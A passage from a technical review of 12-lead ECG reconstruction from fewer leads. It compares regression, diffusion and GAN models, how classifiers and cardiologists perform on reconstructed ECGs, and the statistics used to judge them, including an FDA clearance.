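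| I, II, V2 | 0.971 | 0.950 | 0.901 | 0.895 | −0.011 |
| I, II, V1, V4 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.908 | 0.902 | −0.004 |
| Real twelve leads | | | 0.912 | | |

Infarction detection depended most on having a measured chest lead. The classifier's AUROC for infarction was 0.770 on ECGs reconstructed from lead I, 0.823 from lead II and 0.914 from leads I, II and V1, compared with 0.924 on real ECGs. When each pair contains one ECG with infarction and one without, the classifier therefore ranks 23 percent of pairs in the wrong order using reconstructions from lead I, compared with less than 8 percent using real ECGs.

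Leads I and II gave almost the same chest-lead PCC, 0.919 and 0.917, but lead II gave a clearly higher AUROC. This may be partly because the chest-lead PCC leaves out the limb leads. Doctors look for an infarction of the heart's lower wall in leads II, III and aVF. The network had to estimate all three when it received only lead I, but only III and aVF when it received lead II. From lead I, its median PCC was just 0.730 for lead III and 0.713 for aVF.

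But lead II had no clear advantage on the 12 individual labels the classifier also scored, mostly for rhythm and conduction. The two leads were nearly equal in PTB-XL (0.920 for lead I and 0.921 for lead II), and lead I was slightly ahead in Georgia (0.841 against 0.831) and in China (0.897 against 0.888). The best single lead depends on the diagnosis, which an average correlation can't show.

### A linear filter is hard to beat

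From lead II alone, the network's AUROC was 0.055 higher than the linear filter's. Adding a chest lead reduced the advantage to 0.006 or 0.007. In Georgia, with leads I, II and V1, the network scored 0.871 and the filter 0.869, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The filter also needs far less compute and is easier to inspect.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they tested all 4,094 possible sets of one to eleven measured leads with a fixed classifier. With one measured lead, their best neural network had a PCC of 0.783 and their best linear model 0.533, but their macro F1 scores were closer, at 0.558 and 0.526. With six or more leads, the F1 scores of all their models were within 0.005 of each other.

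They also give an example in which a higher PCC went with a worse diagnosis. On Chinese ECGs, linear reconstruction from leads III, aVR, V2 and V4 had a PCC of 0.889 and an F1 of 0.691, compared with 0.770 and 0.706 from leads II, V1, V2 and V5. But the other four limb leads can be calculated exactly from III and aVR, so four of the eight leads reconstructed from the first set had a PCC of 1. The remaining four must have averaged about 0.778, so most of the difference in PCC comes from those limb leads.

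### What the external results cover

With three or four measured leads, the AUROC on reconstructed ECGs was within 0.004 of the AUROC on real ECGs in Georgia and China. For leads I, II and V1 in Georgia, the difference was +0.001, with an interval of −0.003 to +0.004. This interval suggests that reconstruction lowers the AUROC by no more than about 0.003, though it doesn't prove that the two are equal.

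However, the external tests used only the 12 labels, which include atrial fibrillation, bundle branch blocks, extra beats and hypertrophy but not infarction or ST changes. Within PTB-XL, reconstruction from lead I lowered performance much less on the 12 labels (by 0.025) than on the five groups (by 0.094). The external results therefore support the use of reconstructed ECGs mainly for rhythm and conduction.

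The results also depend on one classifier, as Lomoio and colleagues acknowledge. *Multi-Label 12-Lead ECG Classification on the PTB-XL Dataset* (Mert, Akdoğan and Üvet, 2026) reports stronger classifiers on the same split of the dataset, with a macro AUROC of 0.930 for a single model and 0.936 for a combination of models. A stronger classifier might rely on finer details, which a reconstruction is more likely to lose.

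A fixed classifier may also do badly on reconstructed ECGs only because they differ from its training data. Zhang and colleagues checked this by retraining the last layer of their classifier on reconstructed ECGs. F1 went from 0.6286 to 0.6292 with one set of four leads and from 0.6532 to 0.6499 with a set of seven. These changes are small, so the difference from the training data was probably not the main problem, although retraining the whole classifier would have been a stronger test.

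### Why regression beats diffusion on correlation

When reconstructing ECGs from lead II, the regression model had a median PCC of 0.914 and the six-step diffusion model had 0.862. The diffusion model's PCC rose to 0.903 when it generated the ECG in a single step.

This order is what theory predicts, even for a perfect diffusion model. As before, let $X$ be the measured leads, $Y$ the true voltage and $m(X)$ the conditional mean, which an ideal regression model returns. An ideal diffusion model instead returns a random draw $\hat{Y}$ from the voltages that are plausible given $X$. For a given $X$, the draw and the truth are independent and have the same distribution, so

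$$E\big[(Y - \hat{Y})^2 \mid X\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(Y, \hat{Y}) = \mathrm{Var}(m(X)), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y}) = \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The expected squared error is twice that of the regression model. With $R^2$ as the share of variance that $m(X)$ explains, the correlations are

$$\mathrm{Corr}(Y, m(X)) = R, \qquad \mathrm{Corr}(Y, \hat{Y}) = R^2.$$

If the regression model's PCC of 0.914 were the best possible, a perfect diffusion model would have a PCC of 0.914², or about 0.835. The six-step model's PCC was higher, at 0.862. The comparison is rough because the published figures are medians over many traces, but it shows that a lower PCC does not necessarily mean a worse model. One-step generation comes close to regression because a network turning pure noise into an ECG in a single step minimizes squared error by returning the mean.

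It is harder to say which kind of model is better for patients. Suppose that, given their measured leads, 100 patients each have a 30 percent chance of an ST elevation of 0.2 mV in V4, and that 30 of them actually have it. An ideal regression model reconstructs an elevation of 0.06 mV for every patient, below that lead's threshold of 0.1 mV. It therefore misses all 30 patients and raises no false alarms.

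An ideal diffusion model that generates one ECG per patient shows the full elevation in a random 30 percent of patients. On average, that includes 9 of the 30 ill patients and 21 of the 70 others. The model makes 42 errors, compared with 30 for regression, but it finds some of the ill patients whom regression always misses. It would be most useful to generate many ECGs for each patient and report that about 30 percent of those ECGs show an elevation.

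Lomoio and colleagues suggest using diffusion to express uncertainty in this way but did not test it. They ran the classifier on the one-step ECGs, which scored 0.835 against 0.843 for regression, but not on the six-step ECGs, so their results don't show how a classifier would handle random draws.

### What separate scaling hides

Before training and testing, Lomoio and colleagues rescaled every lead of every five-second piece. If $\mu$ is the mean of the trace and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the scaled trace is

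$$z_n = \frac{x_n - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose a reconstruction gets the shape of a lead right but the voltage wrong, so that $\hat{x}_n = a x_n + b$ with $a > 0$. Its mean is $a\mu + b$ and its standard deviation is $a\sigma$, so the real and reconstructed traces are identical after scaling, and the classifier gives the same answer for both. A model could halve every voltage in V5 without changing the AUROC, so this test can't detect an overall shrinking of the chest leads like the one Presacan and colleagues measured.

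Scaling each lead separately also removes the relative sizes of the leads. Doctors compare leads to check whether the R wave grows from V1 toward V4, and the criteria for hypertrophy add voltages from different leads. Scaling preserves the relative sizes of waves within one lead, so the classifier can still detect that an ST segment is high compared with the R wave, but not whether the elevation is 0.1 or 0.2 mV.

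The real ECGs went through the same scaling, so the classifier could not use voltage in either version. Its AUROC for hypertrophy was 0.842 on real ECGs and 0.830 on reconstructions from four leads. The small difference shows that the reconstruction kept the clues in the shape of the waves, but not whether it kept the voltages that doctors would measure. Lomoio and colleagues list this as a limitation and stored each lead's original mean and standard deviation so that later work could test the voltages.

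### A reconstruction cannot add information

A reconstructed ECG is a function of the measured leads, plus random noise if the model is a diffusion model. Noise contains nothing about the patient, so reconstruction can't add diagnostic information. With $D$ for the diagnosis, $Z$ for the noise, $f$ for the model and $I$ for mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), this is

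$$I\big(D;\, f(X, Z)\big) \le I(D;\, X).$$

A simpler argument gives the same result for classifiers. Applying a classifier $g$ to the reconstruction $f(X)$ gives a classifier $g(f(X))$ whose only input is the measured leads $X$. The best possible classifier for the measured leads must therefore perform at least as well as $g$ does on the reconstruction.

The AUROC of 0.903 from leads I, II and V1 therefore shows that these three leads contain enough information to reach that score. The fair comparison is again with a classifier trained directly on the measured leads. Lomoio and colleagues explain the limit but did not train such a classifier, and neither did Chen and colleagues, whose baseline had eleven empty channels.

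Qi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Feature Reconstruction for Enhanced Single-Lead ECG Classification*, did make the comparison. They used CPSC2018, with nine classes, and 64,104 ECGs from CODE-15%, a public dataset with seven. The scores are macro F1:

| Classifier input | CPSC2018 | CODE-15% |
|---|---|---|
| Real twelve leads | 0.781 | 0.935 |
| Lead I alone | 0.671 | 0.909 |
| Twelve leads reconstructed by MCMA | 0.688 | 0.905 |
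| Twelve leads reconstructed by the GAN of Joo and colleagues | 0.680 | 0.909 |
| Lead I, with a network trained to imitate twelve-lead features | 0.736 | 0.919 |

Reconstructing the ECG didn't help on the larger dataset, but on CPSC2018 it raised F1 by 0.009 or 0.017. This gain is consistent with the limit, which applies to the best possible classifier. A classifier trained on a few thousand ECGs falls short of that, and a reconstruction can present the same information in a form that is easier to learn from.

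The last row is stronger evidence for the same point. Qi and colleagues trained a network to predict, from lead I alone, the internal features that a twelve-lead classifier would compute. The network did not reconstruct the missing leads, but its F1 on CPSC2018 was 0.065 higher than that of the ordinary lead I classifier. Comparing reconstruction with a weak lead I classifier can therefore make reconstruction look more useful than it is.

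Guan, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing 12-Lead ECG from 3-Lead ECG using Variational Autoencoder*, may have had this problem. They reconstructed the ECG from leads II, V1 and V5, and trained the last layer of a large existing classifier on the reconstructed ECGs. The macro AUROC on MIMIC-IV-ECG was 0.833 for the reconstructions, compared with 0.784 for the three leads alone and 0.847 for real twelve-lead ECGs. The three leads contain all the information in the reconstruction, so the gain of 0.049 must come from how well the classifier handled each kind of input.

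Their single-lead results are a further warning sign. For left axis deviation, the AUROC was 0.28, and reversing the classifier's answers would have raised it to 0.72. A properly trained single-lead classifier should not score so far below 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

Some classifiers don't need reconstruction. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* describes an atrial fibrillation detector that was not retrained for each set of leads. Its AUROC fell only from 0.978 with twelve leads to 0.963 with two, but its sensitivity fell more, from 0.880 to about 0.805. The paper also cites a 2021 competition in which entries could use a separate model for each set of leads and scored about as well on two leads as on twelve.

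Reconstruction is still useful for people who have only a twelve-lead program or want a familiar layout, but doctors should know that the reconstructed leads add no evidence beyond the recorded leads.

### Equal scores can hide different diagnoses

Suppose that 20 of 100 patients are ill. A classifier flags 20 patients on the real ECGs, of whom 16 are ill. On the reconstructed ECGs, it again flags 20 patients, of whom 16 are ill. Both times there are 16 true positives, 4 false positives and 4 missed cases, so F1 is 32/40 = 0.80.

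The errors can nevertheless affect completely different people. If the 4 missed patients are different each time, the two readings disagree on 8 ill patients. If the 4 false alarms are different too, they disagree on another 8 patients:

| | Reconstructed: flagged | Reconstructed: not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Real: flagged** | 12 | 8 |
| **Real: not flagged** | 8 | 72 |

The two readings agree on 84 patients. Each flags 20 percent of patients, so chance alone would give an agreement of 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and

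$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.50.$$

If the errors had affected the same patients both times, kappa would have been 1 and the F1 scores would still have been 0.80.

A paired bootstrap compares the same patients but does not solve this problem, because it estimates only the difference between two overall scores, which is zero here. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired diagnoses, would also show no difference, because the diagnosis changes from right to wrong in 8 patients and from wrong to right in 8 others.

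*Time-Dependent ECG-AI Prediction of Fatal Coronary Heart Disease* compares twelve-lead and single-lead models. Their AUROCs did not differ significantly in either of two patient groups, but kappa between their predictions was only 0.68 in one group and 0.64 in the other. These models used real leads, but the same disagreement can occur with reconstructed ones.

Palanchuk also compared one-lead and twelve-lead models that sorted patients into three ranges of a blood marker for heart failure. Their macro AUROCs were close, at 0.738 and 0.752, but the twelve-lead model classified 277 more ECGs correctly in the lowest range and 108 fewer in the middle range.

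The widths of the intervals published in BiMa-ECGSR give a rough estimate of how closely the AUROCs on real and reconstructed ECGs moved together across the bootstrap rounds. The correlation was about 0.96 with four measured leads, but only about 0.6 with lead II alone. With lead II, the classifier therefore seems to have had trouble with somewhat different patients than on real ECGs. Comparing the individual predictions would show directly whether it did.

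A study should set the alarm thresholds on separate real ECGs, keep them fixed, and report the following for each diagnosis:

- the two-by-two table of results on real and reconstructed ECGs, separately for patients with and without the condition
- the share of correctly detected cases that the reconstruction loses
- Cohen's kappa with a confidence interval
- how much the classifier's score changes for individual patients, including the largest changes

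Separate tables matter for rare conditions, because agreement on healthy patients can make the overall figure look excellent. *Artificial intelligence-assisted remote detection of ST-elevation myocardial infarction* reports one such overall figure for a related problem. Before using an AI program with a new ambulance device, the researchers compared its results on signals from that device with its results on signals from the device it was developed for, and found a kappa of 0.88 across 194 ECGs.

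Agreement is different from accuracy. If the classifier misses an infarction on the real ECG, it will also miss it on a perfect reconstruction. Kappa measures whether the reconstruction can replace the real ECG for that classifier, while F1 and AUROC measure whether the diagnoses are right.

### When generated ECGs score higher than real ones

In 2023, researchers at the Asan Medical Center in Seoul obtained a result that seems to break the information limit. Yoon and Joo, in *Generated ECG signal feasibility evaluation for classification*, reported a mean F1 of 0.81 for twelve-lead ECGs that a GAN had generated from lead I, and 0.70 for the real twelve-lead ECGs. Their full paper, *Classification feasibility test on multi-lead electrocardiography signals generated from single-lead electrocardiography signals* (2024), adds scores for the real lead I:

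| Diagnosis | F1, real lead I | F1, real twelve leads | F1, generated twelve leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Right ventricular hypertrophy | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

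The generated ECGs are a function of lead I, so an ideal classifier would score at least as well on lead I, or on the real twelve leads that include it, as on the generated ECGs. The scores of 0.60 and 0.70 must therefore reflect a weakness in how the classifiers learned from real ECGs.

Yoon and Joo trained and tested a separate classifier for each kind of input, all with the same network design. A classifier trained on generated ECGs can learn any regular pattern that the GAN produces, including patterns no doctor would recognize. It can also benefit from the GAN's training on ECGs from the hospital's own database, which were not used to train the classifier for real ECGs.

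Noise may also have contributed to the gap. Yoon and Joo did not filter the real ECGs, and they suggest that the GAN fills in missing data and reduces baseline drift. If so, the GAN worked partly as a noise filter, and filtering the real ECGs should narrow the gap.

The size of the gap is hard to accept under either explanation. Qi and colleagues gained at most 0.017 in F1 by reconstructing the ECG from lead I, while Yoon and Joo gained 0.21. A flawed data split could also contribute. Yoon and Joo cut each ten-second ECG into 2.5-second pieces, and if pieces of the same recording were in both the training and test sets, a classifier could partly recognize recordings instead of diseases. This would distort the comparison if it happened more with one kind of ECG than another.

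A fixed classifier trained on real ECGs would help distinguish these explanations. If it scored lower on the generated ECGs than on the real ones, their advantage would come from the separate training. If it scored higher, noise removal would be more plausible.

Even a fixed classifier can perform better on generated ECGs than on real ones. Zhang and colleagues trained their reconstruction models and their classifier on PTB-XL and tested them on ECGs from China. For several sets of leads, the classifier's F1 was a few percentage points higher on the reconstructed ECGs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reconstruction helps the classifier by making foreign ECGs look more like PTB-XL. They do not recommend relying on this effect, because reconstruction may also smooth away variation that matters for diagnosis.

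Lomoio and colleagues used the same Chinese database and found no such advantage. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.926 on real ECGs, and none of the reconstructions scored higher. The two studies used different labels, but the difference in scaling may matter more. Zhang and colleagues scaled all ECGs by the averages of PTB-XL, so the Chinese ECGs kept their different voltages, while Lomoio and colleagues scaled each trace by its own values.

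The scores differ too. ST and T-wave changes were about twice as common in Zhang and colleagues' Chinese ECGs as in PTB-XL, so shifting the classifier's outputs across the alarm threshold could raise F1 without changing AUROC.

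## Cardiologists as judges: looking real and giving the right diagnosis

A classifier can read thousands of ECGs in minutes, but in practice a doctor usually makes the diagnosis, so some researchers have shown generated ECGs to cardiologists. In some studies the cardiologists guess whether each ECG is real or generated, and in others they make a diagnosis from it. A generated ECG can pass for real and still lead to the wrong diagnosis, yet papers sometimes present good results on the first task as evidence of clinical value.

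### Real or generated?

Guan and colleagues published a journal version of their study in May 2026 and named their network WearECG. It reconstructs the ECG from leads II, V1 and V5. Three cardiologists tried to tell real ECGs from generated ones in a balanced set of 50. They were right on 52, 44 and 44 percent, which is close to guessing. Guan and colleagues count this as a feature-level check, but it doesn't measure any interval or wave height.

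Fifty ECGs are too few for a precise result. The 95 percent Wilson confidence interval is 39 to 65 percent for 26 right answers out of 50, and 31 to 58 percent for 22 out of 50. Someone who guesses every time gets between 18 and 32 right in about 97 percent of such tests, but a cardiologist with a true accuracy of 60 percent would score 32 or less about three times in four. Pooling the three readings gives 70 of 150, with an interval of 39 to 55 percent, but this treats the answers as independent even though all the readers saw the same ECGs. The test therefore rules out the generated ECGs being easy to spot, but it could have missed a modest ability to spot them.

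Sarquella-Brugada, Behr and Conte (2025), in *Synthetic electrocardiograms for Brugada syndrome*, used many more ECGs. Brugada syndrome is an inherited disorder that can cause sudden death, and its typical sign is an unusual ST elevation in leads V1 and V2. Seven cardiologists, each with more than 15 years of experience, judged 2,244 ECGs, half from real patients and half from a GAN, in two rounds at least two hours apart. Accuracy was 40 percent in the first round and 42 percent in the second. Sensitivity was 58 percent both times, and specificity rose from 22 to 26 percent. The researchers conclude that specialists can't adequately distinguish the synthetic ECGs from real ones.

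However, 40 percent is too low for guessing. With 2,244 independent guesses, accuracy would almost always fall between 48 and 52 percent. Sensitivity and specificity would also add up to about 100 percent, because a guesser would call both kinds of ECG "synthetic" equally often. Here they add up to 80 and 84 percent. Whichever kind counts as positive, the cardiologists in the first round called synthetic ECGs "real" 20 percentage points more often than real ones. They seem to have noticed a difference but interpreted it the wrong way round. Reversing all their answers would have given an accuracy of 60 percent.

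One possible reason is that the GAN's ECGs were cleaner or closer to the textbook pattern than those of real patients. A few readers could also have caused most of the effect. Readers' agreement with their own answers across the two rounds ranged from a kappa of −0.12 to 0.80, so at least one cardiologist followed a fairly consistent rule while another answered almost at random.

Experts can sometimes tell simulated ECGs from real ones. In *MedalCare-XL*, Gillette, Gsell and colleagues (2023) produced 16,900 ECGs by simulating the heart's electrical activity with physical models instead of training a neural network. Six clinicians each judged 50 simulated and 50 real ECGs, all healthy, and were right in 464 of 600 cases, or 77 percent. They cited clues such as R waves that changed oddly from lead to lead, pointed T waves and a lack of noise. They also mistook a quarter of the real ECGs for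 simulated ones.

The lack of noise has nothing to do with the diagnosis. Adding recorded noise to the simulated ECGs would probably make them more convincing without making them more correct.

### A convincing ECG of the wrong patient

A real-or-generated test compares generated ECGs as a group with real ECGs as a group. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of real ECGs and $q(x)$ that of generated ones. If half the ECGs in the test are real, the highest accuracy that any reader can reach is

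$$A_{\max} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\int \lvert p(x) - q(x)\rvert\,dx.$$

The formula doesn't include which patient each generated ECG belongs to. Suppose a program ignores the measured leads and returns a random real ECG from a hospital archive. Then $p = q$, and no cardiologist can do better than 50 percent. If one patient in five has an infarction, the returned ECG shows an infarction 20 percent of the time, whether or not the patient has one.

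A model that gets only the sick patients' ECGs wrong is nearly as hard to catch. Suppose it turns every infarction into a convincing normal ECG and makes no other mistakes. If one patient in five has an infarction, a reader's best strategy is to call every ECG with an infarction "real" and every other ECG "generated". This gets 20 percent of the real ECGs and all the generated ones right, which is an accuracy of 60 percent if there are equal numbers of each. In a test with 50 ECGs, that is 30 right answers on average, which is within the range expected from guessing. A test as small as the one for WearECG would therefore probably miss a model that turns every infarction into a normal ECG.

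For example, the reconstructions by Presacan and colleagues looked natural, but the height of their R wave in V3 was almost unrelated to the patient's true value.

### Infarction readings without a comparison

Guan and colleagues also asked physicians to look for infarction in 55 generated ECGs, without access to the original recordings. The physicians found all 26 infarctions but also reported one in 16 of the other 29 ECGs. Sensitivity was 100 percent (95 percent interval 87 to 100), specificity 45 percent (28 to 62) and accuracy 71 percent.

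The perfect sensitivity is weak evidence of accuracy by itself, because a physician who reports an infarction in every ECG also reaches 100 percent. Of the reported infarctions, 62 percent were real, but this share depends on almost half of the patients having had one. If 50 out of 1,000 people had an infarction, the same error rates would produce about 524 false alarms along with the 50 correct reports, so only 9 percent of the reports would be right.

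Guan and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction may exaggerate abnormal patterns, or that the physicians were cautious because they thought of the task as screening. The physicians' readings of the 55 original ECGs would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report any. For example, if the physicians had also raised 14 false alarms on the originals, the reconstruction would have added only two of the 16. The paper describes the 29 ECGs as normal cases, and physicians would seldom see an infarction in more than half of normal ECGs, so the reconstruction probably caused at least some of the false alarms.

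The paper's results for classifying infarct location also suggest that the reconstruction loses information. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, the source of the training data, the macro AUROC was 0.876 for reconstructed ECGs and 0.882 for real ones. On PTB-XL, it was 0.789 for reconstructed ECGs and 0.876 for real ones. The paper's other comparison on PTB-XL, which covers 24 diagnoses, is unreliable because for 19 of them the score for real ECGs matches the score on MIMIC-IV-ECG to four decimals, which looks like a copying error.

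### Infarction readings with a comparison

In a larger study, *AI-enhanced reconstruction of the 12-lead electrocardiogram* (Mason, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), cardiologists read both the original and the reconstructed ECGs. The study used 627,842 ECGs from 277,174 patients of a Californian hospital system. One version of its network generated the chest leads from leads I and II, and another also received V3. The version with V3 explained 73 percent of the variance in the missing traces, compared with 54 percent for the version without it.

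They first tested the reconstructions with a classifier for acute infarction. Its AUROC was 0.95 on the original ECGs, 0.95 on the reconstructions that used V3 and 0.92 on those from leads I and II alone. They scaled all leads using the same fixed range, −2.5 to 2.5 mV, so the classifier could still use the voltages. This makes the result stronger than one from a test like Lomoio and colleagues', which scaled each trace by its own standard deviation.

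For the reading test, Mason and colleagues selected 119 ECGs with signs of ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI) and 119 without. Two experts who did not take part in the test had agreed on the correct answers beforehand. Each ECG had three versions: the original, one reconstructed from two leads and one reconstructed from three. Each of the three cardiologists received a different version at random, so nobody saw the same patient twice and nobody knew which ECGs were real. They could answer "STEMI", "non-STEMI" or "unable to determine".

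| ECG version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.7 ± 8.5% | 100% | 84.6 ± 4.6% |
| Reconstructed from I, II and V3 | 62.4 ± 8.8% | 100% | 81.4 ± 5.0% |
| Reconstructed from I and II | 51.3 ± 9.0% | 100% | 75.5 ± 5.5% |

The cardiologists' sensitivity was 62 percent on the reconstructed ECGs, but they also missed 31 percent of the infarctions on the real ones (first row), so the reconstruction explains only part of the low sensitivity. Mason and colleagues think the cardiologists were cautious because they had no other information about the patients and didn't know that half of the ECGs showed an infarction. The physicians in the WearECG study tended to report infarctions more readily, so comparing the two studies' sensitivities would mostly reflect this difference between the readers.

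Mason and colleagues conclude that the three-lead reconstruction is not inferior to the original ECG. A non-inferiority test checks whether a loss is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, which here was 10 percentage points of accuracy. The reconstruction passed (p = 0.026).

That margin is more generous than it looks. Half of the ECGs showed an infarction, so accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

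$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2}.$$

Specificity was 100 percent for both versions, so a 10-point loss in accuracy would mean a 20-point loss in sensitivity. A reconstruction could therefore count as non-inferior even if it caused doctors to miss almost 20 more infarctions in every 100.

The published percentages fit 79 of 115 infarctions found on the original ECGs and 73 of 117 on the three-lead reconstructions, which suggests that the analysis left out a few answers of "unable to determine". These counts also reproduce the p-value of 0.026. They imply that sensitivity fell by 6 points, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 6. The same test applied to sensitivity, with a margin of 10 points, would give a p-value of about 0.28, so the reconstruction would fail. The data are therefore compatible with either a small loss or a large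 one.

With two leads, the cardiologists' sensitivity fell by 17 points, although the classifier's AUROC fell by only 0.03. Some of the difference arises because AUROC averages over all alarm thresholds, while the cardiologists used a strict one. Still, a small drop in a classifier's score can accompany a large drop in the number of infarctions doctors find.

### How much cardiologists vary on their own

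Cardiologists often disagree about the same ECG, and sometimes with their own earlier reading. If a cardiologist diagnoses an original ECG and its reconstruction differently, the reconstruction may be wrong or the cardiologist may have changed their mind. A study can distinguish these explanations by having the same cardiologist read some ECGs twice without knowing it.

Kovács and colleagues did this with a method that describes each heartbeat by a small set of mathematical curves and redraws the ECG from them. It starts from the complete recording of every lead, so unlike lead reconstruction it doesn't have to guess anything. Three cardiologists read 64 three-lead ECGs, half of them originals and half redrawn, and 12 of the readings were repeats. An original and its redrawn version never appeared in the same batch. For each wave, the cardiologists chose from a list of simple shapes, such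 as positive, negative or biphasic (partly above and partly below the baseline). The kappa values were:

| Feature | Original against redrawn, same reader | Different readers, same ECG | Same reader, same ECG twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P wave | 0.25 to 0.73 | 0.44 to 0.65 | 0.49 to 0.82 |
| QRS complex | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.51 to 0.67 | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| T wave | 0.63 to 0.71 | 0.67 to 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.79 |
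| ST segment | 0.33 to 0.41 | 0.42 to 0.49 | 0.08 to 0.78 |

Switching to another cardiologist changed the answers about the QRS complex more than switching from the original ECG to the reconstructed one. Disagreement between cardiologists is a reasonable standard for acceptable error in a hospital where several of them share the work. But it is lenient, because the reconstruction's errors add to that disagreement.

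The last column is a stricter standard. Three cardiologists each assessed the P wave, QRS complex and T wave, giving nine comparisons. In eight of them, the cardiologist's readings of the original and redrawn ECGs agreed less than their two readings of the same ECG. The method therefore probably changed some wave shapes slightly, although the kappa values are uncertain with only 12 repeated ECGs.

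Some low values in the table reflect a known weakness of kappa rather than poor reading. When one cardiologist judged ST elevation twice in 36 traces, 35 answers matched, but kappa was exactly 0. The cardiologist saw elevation in one trace in one round and in none in the other. The agreement expected by chance was therefore also 35/36, and kappa counts only agreement beyond chance. A test needs enough ECGs with the abnormality for kappa to measure whether readers agree on it.

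The cardiologists also wrote down a main diagnosis, which stayed the same between the two versions in 73, 88 and 92 percent of cases. An expert reviewed the cases where it had changed and found that the redrawn ECGs had lost some of the ST-segment information that doctors need to diagnose an infarction. Yet the cardiologists had mostly rated the redrawn ECGs as clearer than the originals.

Reading studies can also make a reconstruction look too good. In early trials, Kovács and colleagues noticed that even experienced physicians rarely diagnosed a bundle branch block from only three leads unless it was very clear. If a physician calls both the original and the reconstruction normal because neither is clear enough, the two readings agree. Kovács and colleagues also advise against showing the two versions side by side, which an earlier study had proposed, because people tend to find the same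 features in both.

The diagnostic test in *MedalCare-XL* shows how low baseline accuracy can be. Two cardiologists each diagnosed 50 simulated and 50 real ECGs covering five conditions, choosing from 11 labels. They were right in 101 of 200 readings (51 percent). On its own, this figure could mean that the simulated ECGs were poor, that the task was hard or that the cardiologists were careless.

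The results are more useful when separated by type of ECG. The cardiologists were right in 62 percent of readings of real ECGs and 39 percent of readings of simulated ones. The task was hard even with real ECGs, as they disagreed with the PTB-XL label more than a third of the time, although PTB-XL gives these labels full certainty. The difference of 23 points, with an interval of roughly 10 to 36 if all readings are independent, measures how much worse the simulated ECGs were at showing the disease. Gillette and colleagues knew the correct diagnosis for each simulated ECG because they had built the disease into the heart model.

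### Models fitted to one patient

A study also has to choose the right moment to record the two versions before cardiologists compare them. In *Reconstruction of 12-Lead Electrocardiogram from a Three-Lead Patch-Type Device*, Sohn, Yang and colleagues (2020) used a small patch on the upper left chest and fitted a separate model to each person. They compared a linear model with an LSTM, a neural network for time series, in 30 patients with 66 abnormal findings. A program applied fixed criteria, such as an ST elevation of at least 0.1 mV, and a clinician checked the results.

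The linear model had an average RMSE of 0.053 mV, about half that threshold, but it missed many ST changes and most cases of a thickened left ventricle. The LSTM had an RMSE of 0.020 mV and avoided these problems. Sohn and colleagues report that its ECGs were identical to standard ECGs in their ability to show abnormalities.

However, Sohn and colleagues trained each model on the first five seconds of a recording and tested it on the next five. If a patient's ST segment was elevated during the test, it was almost certainly elevated during training too. In real use, the model would be fitted on an ordinary day and needed on the day of an infarction. They point out that the LSTM reproduced abnormal heartbeats that did not occur in the training data, so it did more than repeat what it had seen. But their only test with a gap between training and use was on five healthy volunteers, and the gap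 was five days.

### What a regulator accepted

A commercial product now also fits the reconstruction to the patient. The American company HeartBeam sells a device the size of a credit card that records the heart's electrical activity in three directions for 30 seconds. Its software converts this recording into twelve leads using a linear transformation, which it calculates from a standard 12-lead ECG of the same patient. In December 2025, the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2025), allowed HeartBeam to market the software.

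The FDA clearance covers only a doctor's assessment of normal rhythm and six rhythm disturbances: atrial fibrillation, slow and fast heart rates, an irregular but otherwise normal rhythm, and extra beats from the atria or the ventricles. It excludes infarction, hypertrophy, conduction disorders and abnormal wave shapes. In the official description, the generated ECG is "similar, but not identical" to a standard one. HeartBeam's January 2025 application also included atrial flutter, which is missing from the final list. The FDA first refused the application, and HeartBeam obtained the clearance on appeal.

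The main evidence was VALID-ECG, a study that compared the generated ECG with a standard 12-lead ECG recorded at the same time. According to HeartBeam in April 2025, the study enrolled 198 patients at five sites, evaluated mean differences in intervals and amplitudes, and found 93.4 percent overall diagnostic agreement. The summary published by the FDA reports 127 patients and states that the study met all its endpoints, but gives no figure for agreement. No whole number of patients out of 127 equals 93.4 percent, so the company must have calculated its figure from a different total.

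Neither endpoint is strict on its own. A mean difference near zero can hide large errors in individual patients, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The value of 93.4 percent depends on how many patients had a normal rhythm. In a simplified case with only two possible answers, "normal" and "abnormal", it corresponds to the following kappa values:

| Share called normal on both ECGs | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 93.4% agreement |
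|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.87 |
| 80% | 68.0% | 0.79 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.31 |

The study also doesn't show whether doctors need the nine generated leads for these diagnoses. The FDA had already cleared the same device without the new software, and doctors could use its three recorded leads to assess rhythm disturbances that are not life-threatening. If diagnoses from those three leads alone match diagnoses from the standard ECG just as often, the generated leads add nothing to the diagnosis. HeartBeam now plans to seek permission for heart attack detection, which depends much more on the voltages in the chest leads. A similar level of agreement on rhythm would be little evidence that the device can detect heart attacks.

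## ECGs written from a text report

Unlike HeartBeam's software, which starts from a recording of the patient's own heart, a model that writes an ECG from a text report starts from a few words, such as "sinus rhythm, first-degree AV block", that would fit thousands of different ECGs. *Text-to-ECG* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced this task. In *DiffuSETS*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2025) then trained a model on far more data and proposed testing it at three levels, as ECGGenEval does for reconstruction. They had to use different measures from ECGGenEval's because there is no true trace to compare against.

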